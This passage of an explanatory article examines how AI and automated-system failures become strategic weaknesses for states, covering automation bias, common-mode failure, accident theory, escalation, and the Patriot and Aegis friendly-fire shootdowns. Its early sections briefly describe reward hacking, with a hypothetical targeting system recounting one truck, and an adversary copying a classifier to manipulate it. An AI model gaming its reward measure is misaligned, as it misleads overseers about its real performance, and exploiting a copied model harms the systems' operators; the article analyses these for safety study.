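# AI failures and accidents as a strategic vulnerability for states

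## How an AI failure becomes a weakness of the state

Governments use automated and artificial intelligence (AI) systems to track aircraft and missiles, sort intelligence, suggest targets and check claims for benefits, and they allow driverless cars on public roads. All of these systems fail at times. Most failures do little harm, and the agency repairs the fault. Some harm the state far beyond the immediate damage, because an ally loses confidence, a rival government mistakes a malfunction for an attack, or citizens stop trusting the office that wronged them. A strategic vulnerability is a weakness that can cause a state to lose a war, an ally, its credibility or the working of its institutions. Much of the theory on the subject is older than modern AI and comes from people who studied nuclear power stations, aircraft carriers and the custody of nuclear weapons.

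### Failures, accidents and near misses

An AI failure is a wrong or unauthorised output or action by an AI or automated system in use, whatever the cause. Causes include programming errors, unsuitable data, enemy interference, and operators giving the system tasks it cannot do. An AI accident is an AI failure that does harm nobody intended. A near miss is a failure that somebody catches before it does serious harm.

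A radar system that classifies a flock of birds as a missile has failed. If the officer on duty dismisses the alarm, the result is a near miss, and if a battery fires and hits an airliner, it is an accident. The technical fault is the same in both cases, so near misses are evidence of how likely an accident is. If an enemy planted the false signal to bring the airliner down, the system still failed, but the crash was not an accident because someone intended it.

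Other writers define accidents differently. Booth, Brundage and colleagues (2023), a group from AI companies, universities and think tanks, list accidents separately from inadvertent escalation and use the word "accident" only when a system malfunctions. In *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas also includes accidents that people cause by misusing a system that works exactly as its engineers intended. This broader definition suits the study of states better because repairing software does nothing about misuse.

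### How different systems fail

Rule-based automation follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance. The same input gives the same output, and an investigator can usually read the rule afterwards. Such a system fails when the rule is wrong or when the programmers never considered a case, and it fails the same way on every similar case. Several well-known government failures involved rule-based software with no machine learning. The Global Challenges Foundation contrasts such software with systems trained on data, whose outputs can become unpredictable in situations that the training data did not cover.

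A machine-learning classifier sorts inputs, such as images or tax files, into categories. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the rule for sorting them by adjusting the system's internal numbers until its answers match a large set of examples. The typical weakness of classifiers is brittleness, meaning they perform well within certain bounds but fail badly outside them. Puscas notes that a model trained on thousands of pictures of ships may still miss a ship in unfamiliar weather. Engineers speak of distributional shift when the data in use differ systematically from the training data. A classifier can also learn a spurious correlation. For example, a military vehicle's navigation system that often encounters trees near warehouses may come to treat trees as a sign of a warehouse. Tests are unlikely to reveal either problem if their examples come from the same source as the training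 examples.

Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their characteristic failure is hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact. A report of an invented troop movement can read as smoothly as a report of a real one, so an analyst cannot rely on the prose to tell them apart. Some of these models cope with new situations better than older systems did, but Puscas adds that this ability creates its own safety problems and that more testing is needed.

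An AI agent uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, so it can fail by taking wrong actions as well as by making wrong statements. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, a 50-step task succeeds only about 61% of the time (0.99^50). A second problem is specification, which means conveying to a system what its designer wants. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the stated measure while defeating the measure's purpose. Puscas gives the hypothetical example of a target-recognition system that earns a reward for each military truck it detects, so it circles a small area and counts the same truck repeatedly.

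### Four routes from a fault to strategic harm

An AI failure weakens a state most directly when it destroys lives, equipment or money that the state needs. In the 2003 Iraq war, for example, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft.

Failures can also destroy the trust of operators, citizens or allies. If a tax office wrongly accuses thousands of parents of fraud because its software made errors, people may stop believing its letters even when they are correct.

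Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict starts or widens without any leader intending it. In a scenario from Puscas, a surveillance drone's vision system fails over cluttered terrain near a tense border. The drone strays into the neighbouring country's airspace, and the neighbour mistakes the intrusion for a provocation or an attack.

The remaining route is exploitation by an adversary, who studies how a system fails and then makes it fail on purpose. For example, the adversary can send many inputs to an image classifier, record its answers, build a close copy from them, and use the copy to work out how to manipulate the original.

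Direct loss alone is seldom a strategic vulnerability, since states often lose aircraft and money without lasting consequences. The other routes depend on how people react, and their reactions can cause harm out of proportion to the original fault. One failure can also harm a state by several routes at once. A friendly-fire attack that kills an allied crew, for example, also strains the alliance and reveals the system's weakness to the enemy.

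In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) extend the point about exploitation from single systems to whole states. They argue that a government that lowers its safety thresholds because it believes it is in a race will build flaws into its own defences that adversaries can exploit. They use "safety" as engineers do, to mean preventing hazardous effects on a system's surroundings, and criticise AI companies for adopting looser definitions. Their warning is a forecast based on known weaknesses of AI models, not on a count of attacks.

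### Automation bias, tight coupling and common-mode failure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It matters most for decision-support systems, software that collects, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Reliability strengthens the bias. An operator who has found a system right a thousand times has good reason to think another check is a waste of effort, and is out of practice when the system fails. Puscas notes that operators may react wrongly or late when a system fails after a long run of good performance. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, adds that people tend to overestimate any new technology, which would mean the bias is present from the first day of use.

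The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. Automation bias can turn that approval into a formality. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They believe these systems escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly presumed that a person remained in control. But a general warning to distrust the system does not solve the problem, because the system is also useless if its operator ignores correct alarms.

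In a tightly coupled system, each step triggers the next too fast for people to intervene, even if they are alert and sceptical. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania describes a military version in which rival AI systems adjust to each other in fractions of a second, so that a chain of moves unfolds before any commander has seen the first. No single designer controls the whole interaction, because one of the systems belongs to the enemy.

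In a common-mode failure, many users' systems fail at once because they all depend on the same component or model. If 100 government offices each have their own system, and each system fails independently on one day in a hundred, an average of one office fails per day. If all 100 offices instead use the same model, which also fails on one day in a hundred, the average is still one per day, but all 100 fail on the same day.

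| | 100 separate systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of offices failing per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which no office fails | 37% | 99% |
| Days on which five or more offices fail | 0.3% | 1% |
| Days on which all 100 offices fail | practically never (1 in 10²⁰⁰) | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the daily number | about 1 | about 10 |

Most real systems fall between the two columns, because separate offices often buy from the same supplier or train on similar data. If *N* offices each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the variance of the daily number of failures is *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 1 to about 3.3.

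At the same failure rate, a shared model is worse than separate ones if 100 simultaneous failures do more than 100 times the harm of one. For a state they usually do, because no working office is left to take over the urgent cases. The shared model also has advantages. A collapse of every office is hard to overlook, and one repair fixes them all. A shared model may also be better than anything a single office could afford. If it fails on one day in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the average number of failures drops by nine-tenths, but every office fails at once about once every three years.

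Comparing AI errors with human errors overlooks that copies of a model all repeat the same mistakes, while caseworkers make different ones. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety standard because AI systems fail in ways that are hard to predict and unlike human failures. They prefer thresholds that society sets in advance, and cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War. He recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people for nuclear power. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI has no comparable agreed limit, so nobody can tell whether a failure rate of 1% is acceptable.

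### Can organisations prevent accidents?

Two schools of thought disagree about whether good management can keep dangerous technology safe. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, founded the pessimistic one after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He wrote in *Normal Accidents* (1984), "The system caused the accident, not the operators." *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on both schools, presents this line as typical of his view.

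*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the two system properties on which Perrow's theory rests. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly alters the others. In a system with both, small independent faults combine unexpectedly, and the effects spread before the operators understand them. Perrow called the results system accidents, or normal accidents, because he thought them inevitable in systems of this type. He concluded that society should not build such a system if an accident of this kind would be catastrophic. He argued that adding safety devices does not help, because each device adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed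 as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do hazardous work every day with few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes their best-known case, flight operations on aircraft carriers at sea, as the most extreme and least stable activity they had studied. The theory of high-reliability organisations that grew from this work attributes their safety to habits and structure. Leaders put avoiding serious failure first, several independent channels check the same decision, and the people closest to a danger have authority to act on it. Crews train constantly and study their near misses.

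The US Navy counted 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. These are totals rather than accident rates, and equipment changed along with culture. Dulac and colleagues mention the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the mirror landing system among the improvements to carriers.

Their main objection is that the organisations the Berkeley group studied were never tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. War removes that slack, and Dulac and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, as evidence that combat changes how crews perform. They criticise Perrow almost as strongly for considering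 only redundancy as a remedy and overlooking the possibility of making systems simpler and more loosely coupled. Safety measures can work without anyone foreseeing every cause of an accident, as lifeboats do in a shipwreck. For AI, this third position is the most useful of the three because it treats tight coupling as a design decision, which an engineer can change by inserting a delay, a limit or a manual step.

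Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both schools on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which draws on formerly classified archives, according to Princeton University Press. He chose a case that ought to favour the optimists, because nuclear forces had money, discipline and every reason to avoid a mistake. Yet he found a series of near misses, several of them within days of each other during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and set off an alarm at an air base in Wisconsin that wrongly signalled that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft before an official drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators picked up a satellite near Cuba just when somebody had loaded a test tape simulating a Soviet attack, so two unrelated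 errors seemed to confirm each other.

Sagan later named three causes in a conference abstract, *Limits of safety* (1995). Adding redundant safety devices to a complex organisation often produces hidden common-mode failures, tight coupling spreads a failure from one system to the next, and the people involved have narrow interests that limit what the organisation learns from its accidents. The first cause follows the same arithmetic as the example of the 100 offices. If two warning sensors each give a false alarm in 1% of readings, independently, both will do so at once in only 1 in 10,000 readings, and officers may rightly treat their agreement as strong evidence. If both run the same faulty software, they can give a false alarm together in 1 in 100 readings, and the officers will trust them just as much.

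Other records support his picture of frequent trouble. Blair (2014) cites a document, obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, that lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. None of the weapons detonated at full scale on American soil. Blair also notes that safety engineers often lacked the information they needed to make the weapons safer. The United States did learn, though sometimes only after a crash. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and the next day the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

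Optimists point out that somebody or something stopped every one of these errors before it led to a nuclear explosion. Sagan replies that the errors were often stopped by individual common sense, the restraint of Soviet pilots, or luck, none of which an organisation can rely on. His reading fits the details of 1962 better, since the official who intervened by car was not following any procedure. It does not prove that a catastrophe is inevitable, and decades without one are some evidence for the optimists. The two sides disagree about who or what caught the errors and whether the same would happen again, and that question applies equally to AI failures.

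### From a technical failure to a crisis

Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim examine the military side of the problem in *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Strategists in the United States and China hope that AI will let them decide better and faster than an opponent. Hoffman and Kim describe three ways events could unfold when the system fails in the middle of a crisis.

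Accidental escalation, as CSET calls it, occurs when a state uses AI in an offensive operation, or interferes with an adversary's AI, and the effects spread beyond the target. For example, if an attacker corrupted a logistics system and the fault reached an early-warning network, the victim would see what looks like preparation for a much larger attack than anyone ordered. CSET uses "inadvertent escalation" for cases where an AI system that is insecure, badly trained or unsuited to its task gives leaders false information, and they act on it in good faith. In a broader sense, the term means any conflict that no leader intended, which includes both kinds of escalation.

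In the third path, a government escalates deliberately after discovering that somebody has compromised one of its AI systems. It no longer knows whether its critical forces will work or survive, and if war already seems close, its leaders may prefer to strike while they still can. Doubt about the system is enough to cause this, even if the system has never produced a wrong output. An adversary can create that doubt, so exploiting a state's AI systems can also lead to escalation.

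On all three paths, the fault causes damage only in combination with strategic pressure and human factors. The Modern War Institute's *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* lists three pressures that predate AI, drawn from the political scientist Barry Posen: the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps frighten another, the confusion of war, and military doctrines that favour attack. AI makes these worse through a dilemma central to Hoffman and Kim's brief. Leaders use AI to reduce uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy's intentions, but every such system has some chance of failing in an unexpected way, so relying on it adds new uncertainty. Engineers cannot simply remove this uncertainty, because methods that make a model more robust against one kind of failure tend to reduce performance or worsen another kind of failure.

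It is unclear how likely any of this is. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), objects that claims about AI destabilising a crisis rest mostly on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames, with little testing. The objection also applies to the CSET paths, which come from careful reasoning about what could happen. The risk would also differ between states. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects psychology and organisational behaviour to matter more than the technology. He suggests that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (their second-strike capability), the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways. A government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to hand decisions to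 fast machines.

To address this dilemma, Hoffman and Kim would confine AI to narrow questions that suit it, leave the reading of an adversary's intent to people, and consider excluding AI from some areas altogether. They also want senior decision-makers to take part in testing the systems they will later depend on, so that they can recognise a failure. They recommend that the United States explain its safeguards to other states, work with them on technical precautions, and commit to restraint in attacks on AI systems where the risk of escalation is high. Horowitz likewise favours confidence-building measures, such as notifications or a hotline, which lower the risk that states misread each other. Rival governments developed such measures during the Cold War because neither side wanted an accidental war.

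## Air-defence systems that fired on their own side

An air-defence system combines radar, computers and missiles to find attacking aircraft and missiles and shoot them down. It can fail by missing a real attack or by firing at something harmless, and measures that make one error rarer often make the other more common. The US Army's Patriot, a mobile ground-based system, has failed in both ways. A Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile in 1991, and other batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Warships with Aegis, the US Navy's equivalent, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an American fighter in 2024.

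These failures involved rule-based software and the people and equipment around it, but no machine learning. Investigators could therefore read the rule that misclassified an aircraft and recommend a narrower one, which would be much harder with a trained classifier. The crews' situation is more directly relevant to AI. They had seconds or minutes to accept or reject a computer's label, and little other information to check it against.

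### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was guarding the nearby air base but never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer measured time.

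When the radar detects an object that could be a Scud, the computer uses its speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The computer then processes radar echoes only from a small area around that point, called the range gate. An object detected inside the gate counts as a confirmed Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the real missile.

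The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer stored numbers in 24 bits and cut off the rest, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, according to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*. There are 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours, so the total error by then was about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate away from the target:

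| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The 687 metres is the error in where the radar searched, not the distance by which an interceptor missed, since the battery launched none. The figure implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres. Both are far beyond the 50% gate shift at which the Patriot loses a Scud, which takes about 20 hours to build up.

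The computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that a rounding error of one part in a million should not have mattered. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the computer shortens both clock times in the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres. But according to Skeel, programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine to cope with fast missiles and inserted it in only some of the half-dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, leaving the full 0.34-second error, which would have almost cancelled if the old routine had been used everywhere.

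Israeli forces had noticed the drift two weeks before the attack. They attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but officials did not calculate this because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. Engineers had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and to move every few hours.

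The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. When the Scud struck on 25 February, the battery at Dhahran had been running for just over 100 hours. Restarting it, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset its clock to zero. The corrected software arrived on 26 February.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

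The Army nevertheless came out of the Gulf War confident in the Patriot. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, later studied how crews worked with it. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he wrote that the Patriot community's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.) In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills crews needed to keep track of all aircraft around them.

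Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado with a crew of two was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The RAF inquiry, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that a Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, as it began its descent. The battery's screen showed the symbol for such a missile heading straight for the Patriot crew. The classification rules were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

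Identification friend or foe (IFF) is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. A ground unit sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery sent an encrypted signal, Mode 4, and received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This limited link may be why it lacked the codes, and it also left the crew without a full picture of nearby air traffic.

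The air-defence crew had about one minute to decide, according to the inquiry. Hawley gives less than ten seconds and does not explain the difference. The inquiry is probably more reliable on this point because it had witness statements from both countries. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. The crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

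Eleven days later, a battery near Karbala in central Iraq mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and told the air-defence command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. According to an official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

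The summary did not explain what had fooled the operators. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024), a political scientist at George Washington University, points to a known problem with Patriot radars. When several of them operate close together and follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce "ghost tracks", the apparent paths of ballistic missiles that do not exist. If that happened here, the same interference created false tracks at both batteries, and the operators mistook a common-mode failure for independent confirmation.

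Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but no one was hurt.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", but people made the decision to fire in both cases. The crew launched the missile at the Tornado, and the command centre ordered the launch at the F/A-18. Their approval was a weak safeguard because they were looking at the computer's own label, which the Army had trained them to trust.

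The task force thought this protocol suited a heavy missile attack, in which most incoming objects are hostile. In Iraq they were not. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had nine enemy missiles to engage. Suppose a classifier recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for one. It would still raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The Patriots actually shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, and yet those two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 American engagements that Hawley counts. (Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements because he includes the F-16.)

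A rule against shooting at aircraft does not help when the computer has labelled the aircraft as something else. The physicist Theodore Postol, a longstanding critic of the Patriot, suggested such a rule in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, since Iraq's air force was grounded and the batteries had no reason to fire at aircraft. But the Patriots already had no assigned role against aircraft, and in both shootdowns the crews believed they were firing at missiles.

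The US and British governments explained the loss of the Tornado differently. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF on the British aircraft. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot: its classification rules, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolated operation, and IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss had no single cause. Central Command disciplined nobody over either shootdown.

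### Two Aegis cruisers

Aegis combines a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and can automate much of the work between detecting a target and firing at it. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis-equipped cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

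Unlike the Patriot in 2003, Aegis supplied correct data. The airliner was climbing after take-off, but members of the ship's crew reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously fit the evidence to an attack they already expect. Ding presents two other explanations. Aegis displayed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, sometimes on scratch paper. They may also have mistaken falling distance for falling altitude.

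The other explanation involves the numbers Aegis used to identify aircraft. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, who reconstructed the sequence, found that Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, the number another American ship had assigned to the airliner. The number 4474 then passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Aegis did not alert the crew of the Vincennes to the change. When they asked about 4474, they would have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

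The cruiser USS Gettysburg used a later version of Aegis in the Red Sea in December 2024. It was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen that was firing drones and missiles at ships. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025. The ship's equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, failed for about three hours on the evening of 21 December and came back more than two hours before the ship fired on its own side. The ship's IFF also failed intermittently, without the crew on watch knowing.

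The Houthis responded to American air strikes sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defence. The Gettysburg's captain was surprised and called his superiors to raise concerns. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser also reduced its radar coverage that night while its helicopter landed, and that an airborne early-warning aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar.

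People aboard the cruiser Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s approaching the carrier showed up on the cruiser as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. In the early hours of 22 December, local time, the Gettysburg fired a missile at each. The first destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet and fell into the sea. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Seck reports that the officer supervising the strike group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

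The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They added that people at several levels could have prevented it.

### Machine fault, crew error or procurement?

A machine fault explains most of what happened at Dhahran, where the crew never had a target to judge, but it doesn't explain the Vincennes case, because the ship's computer had the right altitude. Crew error better explains the Vincennes and Gettysburg cases, though in both the equipment made the error easier to make. Ding argues that investigators focus on events too close to the accident, and that the decisive mistakes occur years earlier, when the military buys the software.

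The Pentagon has traditionally developed software by the "waterfall" method. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers or sailors try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents. Operators get confusing controls and displays, developers do not learn how people will use the system, and testers find faults too late to fix them.

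His best evidence concerns faults that had already been reported. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, asked for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe, who had served on warships in Vietnam, recalls screaming at his boss about it. He also recalls that the Navy discussed the software requirements with the company in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Tests of the Patriot had also shown that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in training.

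Normal-accident theory would instead predict unexpected interactions between components, and high-reliability theory would point to poor training and organisation. There is some evidence for all three explanations in every case:

| Case | Unexpected interaction | Training and organisation | Weakness in design, or already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Old and new clock routines no longer matched | Warning did not define a "very long" run time | Project office knew of the drift for two weeks |
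| Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft's IFF failed while the battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Training neglected false alarms | Tests had shown the same misclassification |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Possible ghost tracks from several radars | Operators took matching reports as proof | Tests had shown classification errors |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Possible swap of track numbers | Crew had little experience of Aegis under stress | No display of climb or descent |
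| Gettysburg, 2024 | Link, IFF and radar problems close together | Ship was with its group for only 7 of the previous 45 days | Weeks of IFF and Link 16 failures |

Ding accepts that the causes overlap but argues that bad procurement often comes first, producing systems that are too complex or that no crew could operate safely. This is convincing for the missing altitude display, which training could not have fixed, but less so for Dhahran. The project office changed the software within five days of receiving the Israeli data, and delivery took another ten. A specific warning to restart the battery every few hours would probably have saved the soldiers, and it required no new software. Skeel's account also supports Perrow's theory more than Ding allows, because an added safety improvement interacted with the old code in a way nobody had planned.

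Ding also doubts that more experienced crews could have done much better in 2003, because they had so little time and information. But the RAF inquiry found that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and a crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited. Procurement also cannot explain why these batteries fired and others among the coalition's roughly 60 Patriot units did not.

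Testing the theory requires cases in which the military developed software differently, and Ding offers one. In August 2021 the US Air Force planned flights for the evacuation of Kabul with software from Kessel Run, its in-house developer, which builds programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the demand for flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a failure would have had different consequences. Flight-planning software also doesn't have to identify enemies, so its success is little evidence about weapons. All of Ding's cases are American, and he does not compare them with waterfall systems that stayed safe. His article does not cover the Gettysburg incident, which only partly supports his theory. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected other ships too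 and that contractors corrected such faults quickly once the Navy pressed them. But deployment decisions, not software development, isolated the crew from its strike group.

### Trust, procedures and later use

Pilots distrusted the Patriot even before the shootdowns. In his last email home, Lieutenant White listed avoiding American Patriots among his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). Ding writes that other pilots also feared the system because its radars locked on to their aircraft so often. Such distrust is itself dangerous because a pilot who feels threatened may shoot back, as the F-16 pilot did.

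The alliance with Britain held. The RAF inquiry praised the US Army's "excellent co-operation" and said it could not have established what happened so accurately without it. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to check its IFF with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Britain took steps to fit a new IFF system to all its Tornados.

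The Pentagon kept the Patriot too. The Defense Science Board judged its missile defence a substantial success because the batteries had engaged all nine threatening missiles and almost certainly destroyed them all. It expected the Patriot to remain the main American air defence for years and to evolve into a successor that European companies were helping to build. It also called for repairs to the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control. The shootdowns therefore killed people and damaged trust but did not become a strategic vulnerability. The Vincennes shootdown carried a greater risk of escalation because an American warship in Iranian waters had killed 290 people on an Iranian aircraft.

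The Army wrote new software for the Patriot and planned a larger fire-control centre after accepting that two people in a van could no longer make firing decisions alone. When the Army tested these changes in 2006, Hawley found that simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than their training had prepared them for. The request to release the software barely addressed these problems.

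The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the Gettysburg shootdown and has begun 15 training initiatives. It removed the cruiser's captain in January 2025, but it has withheld the names of others it held responsible and any punishments they received. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk from the strike group's poor equipment and limited training. By then, the aircrew's accounts had appeared on social media. The investigators found that the crew were upset because they saw nobody held accountable and nothing done to prevent another shootdown.

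## Two false warnings: the Soviet missile alarm of 1983 and the Chinese cargo ship of 2026

Patriot and Aegis crews had minutes to decide whether to trust a computer's label for an aircraft, and each mistaken shootdown killed the people in one aircraft. Officers who handle nuclear warnings face a similar problem with more at stake. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly disbelieved a satellite system that reported an American nuclear attack. In 2026, according to CNN, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. The Soviet system used rule-based software and infrared sensors, with no machine learning, whereas chatbots run on language models.

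### The satellite alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a land-based nuclear missile, and within minutes it reported four more. It rated the alarm as highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were already very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier and killed all 269 people on board.

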